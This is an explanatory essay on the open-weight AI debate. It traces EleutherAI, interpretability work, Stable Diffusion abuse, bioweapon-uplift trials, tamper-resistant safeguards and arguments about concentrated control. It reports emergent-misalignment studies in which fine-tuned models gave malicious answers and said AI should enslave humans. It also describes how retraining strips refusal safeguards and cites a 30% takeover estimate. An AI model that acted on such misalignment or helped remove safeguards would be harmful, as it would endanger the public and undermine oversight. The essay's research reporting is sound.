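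EleutherAI also helped people who had no interest in safety, since AI companies trained their own models on the Pile. Leahy has acknowledged that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he doubts that it was. He cites safety researchers who used the group's models and core members who went on to work on alignment.

### Leahy and EleutherAI part ways

In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that kept its findings secret unless it had a reason to publish them. He rejects the common description of this as a conversion, saying that EleutherAI under his leadership never wanted to release everything. By his account, the group learned early that models reason better when they write out their steps, and at first kept this quiet.

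Leahy became more alarmed about AI in general. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2026 he closed Conjecture and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, as its *Superintelligent AI* explains. That April he warned a Senate of Canada committee of "catastrophic risks up to and including human extinction". Such a ban would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to anyone who publishes weights, so it is hard to see his current campaign as a defence of closed companies.

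EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023 and kept publishing models. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into the model's limits and biases. The institute still calls the technology potentially dangerous, but says it does "firmly not believe" that employees of a few companies should make the decisions about it. It now works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning and has joined experiments on filtering dangerous material out of training data.

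### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a model through a company's interface sends text and gets text back, which is enough to measure how often the model gives false or harmful answers. Interpretability researchers study how the model produces those answers, so they need access to its internal workings. When a model runs, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Someone with the weights can record these numbers, called activations, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer.

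In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts, using the full GPT-2 that OpenAI had once withheld. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model answered "Seattle". When they added random noise to the numbers that represented "Space Needle", it no longer gave that answer. They then restored the model's original activations, the values it had computed without the noise, one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the name brought "Seattle" back, so they inferred that the model retrieved the fact there. By changing the weights of one such layer, they could make the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Similar edits worked on GPT-J.

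The following year Peter Hase and colleagues, also using GPT-J, found that this tracing method was a poor guide to which layer to edit. They could test the earlier claim because they had the same model.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Without the model's weights, the team could show that this happened but could not look inside GPT-4o for the cause.

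In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by training it on bad advice. They calculated the average difference between the activations behind its harmful answers and those behind its harmless ones, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space. When they removed that direction from the activations, the harmful answers largely disappeared. Removing it also worked on versions of Qwen trained on other kinds of bad advice, which suggests that the different training sets had changed the model in a similar way.

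OpenAI did a comparable study inside GPT-4o that year, so a closed company can do such research on its own models, but outsiders have to take more of its results on trust. The weakness of the open research is that Qwen2.5-14B is a small model, and researchers cannot assume that a frontier model works the same way. If the important behaviour appears only in the most capable models, as EleutherAI suspected, safety researchers will want the weights that people worried about misuse least want published.

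### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, who had studied the offence-defence balance of publication with Dafoe, proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them remotely. A developer would set rules on who could use a model and for what, and would prevent users from copying or altering it to escape those rules. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this, since software on a user's machine is much harder to control.

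In principle this could include interpretability. A researcher would send an experiment to the company, which would run it on its own computers and return the activations but not the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already runs experiments this way on open models too large for most universities. But revealing more about a model also lets an attacker reconstruct more of it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20.

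The political objection, that whoever grants access chooses the critics, is harder to meet. OpenAI picked the four institutions that studied GPT-2, and EleutherAI wrote in 2021 that companies have reason to "downplay risks and discourage security probing". In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued for testing models without permission. Longpre and colleagues also found that companies' access programmes were too narrow and not independent enough.

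A company can also withdraw a model that researchers depend on. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred papers. After researchers protested, it kept Codex available to those it approved.

A government body or an independent institute could choose the researchers instead, which would answer much of this objection. It would need legal power or the company's consent, and it could still misjudge whose questions matter. With open weights, a critic needs nobody's approval. Gokaslan and Cohen, two students with no record in the field, would have been unlikely to get approval.

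### Stable Diffusion

The first open model to cause widespread harm was Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In April 2022 OpenAI had introduced DALL-E 2, which generated images from text descriptions. It had a waiting list, and it blocked sexual images and likenesses of public figures. That August the London company Stability AI, with researchers in Munich and the New York company Runway, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival model that members of EleutherAI's community had helped develop. It ran on a good home computer. Its licence forbade harmful uses, and it came with a filter for sexual images, which anyone could turn off by editing a little code.

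People quickly found uses for Stable Diffusion that its makers hadn't planned. Programmers built it into drawing software. Two hobbyists trained it on pictures of sound waves and turned the pictures it generated into music. Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford added ControlNet, which lets an artist fix a figure's pose or a building's outline with a sketch. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto in Osaka used the model and brain scans to reconstruct pictures people had looked at. ControlNet and the brain research required access to the model's internal layers, which DALL-E 2's users didn't have.

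Outsiders could also inspect Stability AI's training data, which came from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than 5 billion images. David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the list and found over 3,000 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, took it down and later published a cleaned version. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched DALL-E 2's training data in the same way.

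The abuse began within days, when users of the forum 4chan posted fake nude pictures of celebrities. Later, offenders fine-tuned the model on photographs of real children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline.

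Hardly any of these people could have trained an image model, so they were in the group that Shevlane and Dafoe expected published weights to help most. They were not the rich and capable 1% whom EleutherAI had worried about in 2021.

A closed model is not automatically safer, but its owner can restrict it after release. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised pictures of real women on a huge scale because the company had allowed it. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature for everyone. Stability AI could not do the same with Stable Diffusion, because people had downloaded their own copies. In November 2022 it released a second version after removing most sexual images from the training data, but many users complained and stayed with the old one. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then other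 people had posted theirs.

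## Bioweapons, evidence and safeguards, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, six months after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, and the models spread much as Stable Diffusion had. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not get them all removed. By mid-March a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600.

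Vetting recipients does little good if each gets a complete copy of the weights. If Meta had sent them to 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would have been over 99%, by the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

In July 2023 Meta stopped restricting access and published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. It had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but within two days other developers were sharing copies that no longer refused. Retraining can remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

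From 2023, people worried about the misuse of AI focused mainly on biological weapons. They feared that a downloaded model could teach a novice to make a virus that passes from person to person. Such a virus could let a small group kill millions, and it would spread around the world far faster than a vaccine could.

### The SecureBio study

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tried to test this danger with Llama 2 in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Several of them worked at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, and the senior author was Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who had called for better screening of DNA orders.

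Researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play terrorists trying to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. They chose that virus because most people now have some immunity from its descendants, so it probably wouldn't spread today. The participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one retrained not to refuse requests.

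Participants had to state their murderous intentions openly. The researchers reasoned that a perfectly safeguarded future model would refuse every dangerous request, and that even Meta's imperfect version would refuse sufficiently blatant ones. The two versions could therefore stand in for a future model before and after someone removed its safeguards.

Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the modified version almost always tried. The researchers compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information a terrorist would need. No participant collected everything for any route to the virus, though one came very close. When participants missed something, the researchers asked the modified model about it and found that it could answer. These answers are weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers were wrong. The model often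 invented facts and references, which wasted the participants' time.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They acknowledged that a person with the right skills could already work out several routes from websites and scientific papers. Their experiment showed that the modified model would reveal more than Meta's version, but because it had no comparison group that used only the internet, it could not show that a terrorist would learn more from the modified model than from a search engine.

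### "Propaganda or Science?"

In November 2023 the blogger 1a3orn published a long critique, *Propaganda or Science?*, after checking the citations on biological risk in a policy paper that Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Seger's group had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

1a3orn proposed two tests for evidence of this kind. A model adds to the danger only if people can't easily find the same information elsewhere and if a lack of information is what stops them from building a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so a government gains more by guarding uranium than by censoring physics textbooks. If the hardest part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, a model that only explains things removes little of the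 difficulty.

Almost none of the cited evidence passed. Some was speculation that its own authors had labelled as such, and some consisted of statements by Anthropic about tests whose data outsiders couldn't see. In the most-cited experiment, which also came from Esvelt's circle, students questioned chatbots about pandemics, again with no comparison group. 1a3orn added that a similar experiment with a search engine would have produced equally alarming results, and that few people would have concluded that governments should ban search engines.

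1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations involved, giving about $1.4 million to SecureBio and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer and its grantees had made an unfortunate mistake, or that it might have got what it wanted, research just good enough to fill the footnotes of papers that argued for banning open models.

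The criticism of the evidence has held up better than the suggestion about motives. Open Philanthropy had also funded work describing AI as a minor contributor to biological risk, and a researcher at another organisation it funded said the funder had almost never told them what to study. Seger's group had explicitly declined to call existing models too risky. Still, these experiments lacked the unusual care needed in a field where one donor pays for much of the research and advocacy.

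One of the study's authors accepted much of the critique. The team had considered adding a group with only a search engine but decided against it, and the author agreed that the results did not show that current open models substantially helped non-experts. But the team had meant to warn about future models. A model can act as a cheap tutor that answers follow-up questions, and the author expected later models to make fewer mistakes. The author also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

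1a3orn replied that the conclusion rested on a forecast, so an experiment on Llama 2 did little to support it. 1a3orn also argued that most useful laboratory questions sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. This is a good objection to relying on refusals alone, but it is less damaging to the overall case for closed models, because a company can review everything a customer has asked over several weeks, which it can't do when a model runs on a private computer.

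### Trials with a comparison group

Two better-designed studies appeared in January 2024. RAND, an American research institute, gave small teams up to seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and some also had a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4. The answers of those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate on average, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies and suggested, much like 1a3orn, that information might not be the main barrier to an attack.

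Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models improved quickly. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, a skill scientists usually learn in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, then measured how much models of that generation helped people without biological training. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks either with models or with only the internet. Novices were about four times as accurate with models. The researchers had scores from experts with internet access for four of the tests,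 and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

Producing a live virus in a laboratory takes much more than correct answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

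The participants worked alone for eight weeks, four hours a day, on five tasks that imitated the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that scientists use as a research tool. Their only training was in safety and how to use a language model, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

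Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the three central tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69% of people with models managed, compared with 55% of those without, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models came to think less of the models over the weeks.

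The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

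This evidence also applies to open weights, because a leading closed model with its filters off is roughly what someone would have after downloading an equally capable open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so open models have probably surpassed the models the participants used. If the trial is a fair guide, publishing models of that strength did not give many untrained people a virologist's skills within two months. But the models of late 2026 are considerably better. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process.

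The trial studied novices, but most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about people with training, such as a disgruntled virologist, who can spot a model's mistakes and already know how to handle cells. Very few trained people want to commit mass murder, though. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, yet its deadliest modern biological attack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University said that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks to study. With so few cases, nobody can say with much confidence whether attacks are rare because people don't know how to carry them out or because they don't want to.

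### When developers crossed their own thresholds

AI companies had to decide on safeguards before most of this evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

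The companies have kept these classifications for later models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing which biological questions models refuse, OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 might help people who have basic training to develop known weapons, but that it had not reached the next threshold, which concerns helping experts develop new ones.

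A company that says it can't rule out a danger has not shown that the danger is real. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6 that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". The companies also benefit commercially if people believe that strong models need a careful owner. But extra safeguards are expensive and annoy legitimate customers, so the companies had reasons not to adopt them lightly.

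When a closed model crosses the threshold, its developer adds filters, monitoring and checks on customers. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on any of these after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers of open models set their thresholds lower. The recommendation has some credibility because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of leading models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

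Closed models offer less protection than this comparison implies if their safeguards work badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. An open release adds less danger if people can already get such information from closed models.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea behind 1a3orn's first test into a general method. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond that of closed models and existing technologies, such as search engines. The table shows how they applied the method's six steps to fake sexual images of real people, the kind of abuse that followed the release of Stable Diffusion.

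| Step | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat and who would carry it out | People make images of acquaintances or celebrities |
| Measure the risk without open models | Photoshop and simpler AI tools already made such images possible |
| List existing defences | Social media platforms can limit how the images spread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Open models make it much easier for non-experts, and victims have already suffered |
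| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Blocking the models is not feasible, but platforms can act against versions made for abuse |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | Models already published will remain in use |

They concluded that open models had added considerable risk in this case. When they applied the method to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, they found gaps in six, including the SecureBio study. A study with gaps could not show by itself that open models had made society less safe, but they stressed that this did not make the study wrong.

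The method requires people to state what they are comparing a release with, and much of the dispute over Llama 2 arose because people had not done so. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only dangers people have already thought of and does not weigh a release's risk against its benefits, so it cannot settle whether a developer should go ahead.

The method has another weakness when many developers use it in turn. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available. Each developer can truthfully say that it has added very little, but after fifteen releases the models are more than twice as useful to an attacker as they were at the start, without anyone having decided to allow the total increase.

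One remedy is to compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with last month's competitors. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Developers would see from a review that the total had grown too large, but it wouldn't make any of them stop. Each could still use its rivals' releases as an excuse, which Shevlane and Dafoe had wanted to rule out.

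### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked whether open release might still be worthwhile if models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

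Nearly all of those deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and one of about 0.33 points would mean 100,000. He called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to attempt such an attack.

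He did not think the ordinary benefits of open models would justify this. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that open release would add that much to the economy.

But Greenblatt worried more that people would later lose control of far more powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible futures. He thought open weights might reduce this danger by letting safety researchers outside the companies study and modify strong models, and by showing the public what AI can do. This benefit, he thought, probably outweighed the deaths that open weights could cause.

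The 100,000 deaths expected each year would be one in 80,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. If open release lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 80,000, that would balance a year of those expected deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure that open release would lower the risk rather than raise it. The answer therefore depends on guesses about tiny probabilities, as it often does in expected-value reasoning. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which would probably be harmful.

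Given that uncertainty, Greenblatt would not campaign for releases that amounted to "a large tax in blood" in return for a doubtful benefit, but he also thought that people who care most about losing control of AI should not campaign against them. That would be a damaging fight over something that probably helped their cause. He still wanted them to hold companies to their promises and insist on honest testing. He expected to oppose open weights once models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help. He also thought the case against release would become much stronger once models could help develop new biological weapons.

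One reader doubted the main benefit, writing that safety researchers had hardly touched the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly used much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models for research and keep the most capable ones closed, with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some larger models and would probably use more, though he agreed it was quite possible that further releases would barely matter. His argument would also weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models, as Shevlane had proposed under the name "structured access".

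### Safeguards meant to survive release

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned most of what it knows. Training it to refuse changes how it responds but leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a user can recover it by retraining the model. Researchers have tried to prevent this by keeping the model from learning that knowledge in the first place.

Kyle O'Brien, Stella Biderman and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models scored close to random guessing on questions about biological threats and did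 about as well as unfiltered models on other tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still did much worse than models trained on unfiltered text from the start. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering makes a model more than ten times as resistant to this kind of retraining as safeguards added later do.

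Filtering could give the two sides something to agree on. 1a3orn wrote in 2023 that if retraining on scientific papers added little to a model's abilities, developers could safely publish models that had not been trained on virology. The experiment partly supports this, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance in a textbook or through a search tool. No defence O'Brien's team tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Even with such documents, a filtered model might be a worse assistant than one trained on the subject, just as a layperson with a textbook is worse than a virologist. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

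O'Brien's filter also removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and a model trained on little virology is less useful to people developing vaccines. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer that he would exclude the microbiology of infectious diseases and suspected the loss was worth it. Greenblatt guessed that filtering or a similar measure might cut the risk from open models by a factor of two or three, a large reduction that would still leave a third to a half of the risk.

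Other researchers try to make a finished model resist retraining or forget what it has learned. This work on tamper resistance has had disappointing results. Developers of new methods often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). Casper and colleagues found that when other people test these methods, the best ones last several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model worse at other tasks. Tse and colleagues add that some forgetting techniques merely hide the knowledge, so very little retraining can bring it back.

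Because safeguards may not last, developers can test what a model could do without them. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker would, retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computers. They reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold. They wrote that it might be slightly better at biology than other open models but did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI decided that it could publish the weights.

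This was a considerable improvement on testing only the version that a company intends people to use. But it was an argument from marginal risk, so it has the same problem that small increases in risk can add up. It also depended on o3 being safe, and Greenblatt had put the chance that o3, properly tested, was already above such a threshold at perhaps 35%. OpenAI's researchers also found that filtering had not worked well for gpt-oss, whereas it had in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but could not make a precise comparison because companies publish so little about their filtering.

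When Casper and colleagues published their review in 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Casper's co-authors included Seger, Rishi Bommasani, and staff of Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, and of the Center for AI Safety, whose director has often warned of catastrophe. They agreed on a list of 16 unsolved technical problems. Researchers can't predict which training data will give a model which abilities, and they don't know whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material. They have no standard way to test a model against all the changes a user might make to it. They also don't know whether any safeguard can make misuse difficult enough to matter, since a retraining run that takes thousands of steps may still be quick and cheap.

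Defences that don't depend on the model are in some ways more promising. Better screening of DNA orders, which Esvelt wanted, and checks on buyers would hinder an attacker whether they had used an open model, a closed one or a library. Greenblatt thought that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but he did not expect it to be enough once AI could help to invent new biological weapons. In February 2026 Transformer reported that no American law required screening. A presidential order had told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but a later president replaced it, and the deadline for new rules passed without any. A Republican senator and a Democratic one had just introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

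## Who should control powerful models, 2023 to 2025

A company that keeps its model closed can refuse to serve terrorists, but it can also refuse to serve anybody else. In 2023, as governments began to consider rules for the most capable models, open-source advocates argued that this power was the greater danger. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Highly capable AI will give economic, political and perhaps military power to whoever controls it.
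2. If developers keep such models closed, a few companies and governments will have that power.
3. Nobody can count on those few to use it well, or stop them if they don't.
4. Publishing the weights spreads the power among many more people.

Someone who accepts all four has a good reason to favour publication, but still has to weigh it against the harm from misuse.

### The case against closed control

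In his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had argued for releasing GPT-2, opposed proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. He reasoned that somebody can always use a general-purpose tool for harm, so a regulator could guarantee a model's safety only by stopping people from using it directly. The public would get a restricted service, while people inside the company kept the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, anyone who wanted to compete with those insiders would have to train a model or steal one, which would leave the technology to the very rich and the unscrupulous. In the essay's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) reprinted with approval, Howard warned of "potentially rolling back the societal gains of the Enlightenment". He wanted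 governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

Howard's argument gets stronger if AI turns out to be very powerful, and it doesn't require AI to be harmless. Two months earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made the related point that the greatest risks of past technologies came from the people who controlled them.

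Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more combative. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect them from competition, and he told researchers who warned of extinction that they were helping the lobbying. If it succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thought those companies would therefore decide what people read and heard. LeCun also thought language models were a long way from human intelligence and fears of extinction were absurd. Meta stood to gain from open models, though LeCun had defended open research for many years.

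On 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, the Mozilla Foundation published a statement that more than 1,800 people eventually signed. Signatories included LeCun, Stella Biderman, the security researcher Bruce Schneier, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 as a student. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that people can abuse open models but says the same of closed ones, and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. They also wrote that public scrutiny had made technology safer "time and time again", but gave no examples. In the history of software, this has been true mainly when somebody could fix the problems that scrutiny found.

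In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, wrote that by August of that year American companies were settling on a policy of publishing their second-best models and charging for access to the best. He feared a "digital feudalism" in which workers and public agencies had to automate everything they did but were forced to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He would allow developers to publish powerful models by default, and restrict a model only if its risk was unacceptable and nobody could reduce that risk more cheaply. He was willing to require independent testing before release, with the results going to government institutes.

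### Whether the few can be trusted

Brooks asks for confident evidence before a government restricts open models, but digital feudalism is also a forecast. He can point out that people already depend on a few search engines and cloud companies, just as people worried about misuse can point to Stable Diffusion. Neither example is strong evidence about far more capable AI.

Both fears also tend to grow as models become more capable. A model too weak to help a terrorist is probably too weak to let its owner dominate a country. One powerful enough to give its owner that control is also more dangerous in the hands of anyone who downloads it. LeCun's worry is an exception, because a company could shape public opinion with quite ordinary AI if enough people relied on it.

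Whether closed control means control by a few depends on how many companies can keep up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, reported that as of April 2025 only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led a well-known test of difficult science questions. Forethought expected the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rose, but it also reported that more than twenty groups had trained models among the most expensive of their time since 2020, compared with only four before then. Competition between closed companies helps customers who want a lower price or different rules, but not people whom all of the companies refuse to serve.

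The open side's best evidence about accountability came from OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. The board may have been wrong to dismiss him, but its formal authority had little effect once the staff and investors opposed it.

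Companies that keep their models closed still answer to courts, customers and the press. For example, xAI restricted Grok's sexualised images after a public outcry. These checks work best when outsiders can see what a company is doing, so they are less effective for a model it uses only internally.

### What a download gives people

Someone who downloads a model gets the same weights as the company that trained it, but not the company's chips. Suppose a model can do a programmer's job and each copy needs ten chips. A start-up with 100 chips can run ten copies, while a company with a million chips can run 100,000, giving it 10,000 times as much labour from the same model.

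More computing power can also improve each answer. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1, which scored about 20% on a mathematics competition when it used little computing power per question and about 80% when it used much more. Nick Bostrom's 2016 warning about scarce hardware therefore applies to using a published model as well as training one.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that publishing a model can strengthen the company that publishes it. Outside programmers improve the model for free, the company puts their improvements into its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. The paper contrasts this with Linux, which became the basis of real competitors to Windows and macOS. Seger and colleagues expected the most important advances in AI to keep coming from laboratories that could afford enormous training runs.

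Open weights give people independence. If a hosting company raises its prices or objects to a customer's politics, the customer can run the same model somewhere else. Developers can also adapt the models, and by August 2025, according to Brooks, they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Llama. The Tony Blair Institute argues that most of the value of AI will come from using it in existing industries, so countries that can't build leading models can still benefit from open ones.

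Later figures suggest that open models spread the benefits of AI more than they weaken the leading companies. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report that open models accounted for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Users of open models were evidently getting a lot while paying very little, but closed companies took nearly all of the revenue, which they could spend on more chips.

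The supply of open models also depends on the companies that train them. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open source "the path forward" for AI. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and Meta delayed its largest Llama model. Brooks concedes that perhaps only companies with other profitable businesses will give leading models away, and that even they may stop. *If open source is to win, it must go public* therefore proposes "public AI", in which public institutions would provide the computing power and oversight that open models need. People would then depend less on Meta's strategy but somewhat more on governments.

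### Wider access without publishing weights

Open-source advocates often say they want to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people used the word for four different goals. The table draws on both of Seger's papers to show what open weights contribute to each goal.

| What more people would share in | What open weights contribute | Other ways to achieve it |
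|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Developers can adapt models to local needs | Cheap services, or a trusted operator who runs a risky model and shares the results |
| Developing AI | A great deal, although few can afford to train a leading model | Grants of computing power, education, research access |
| Profiting from AI | Users pay the developer nothing, and competition lowers prices | Taxes, or a binding promise by companies to give away extreme profits |
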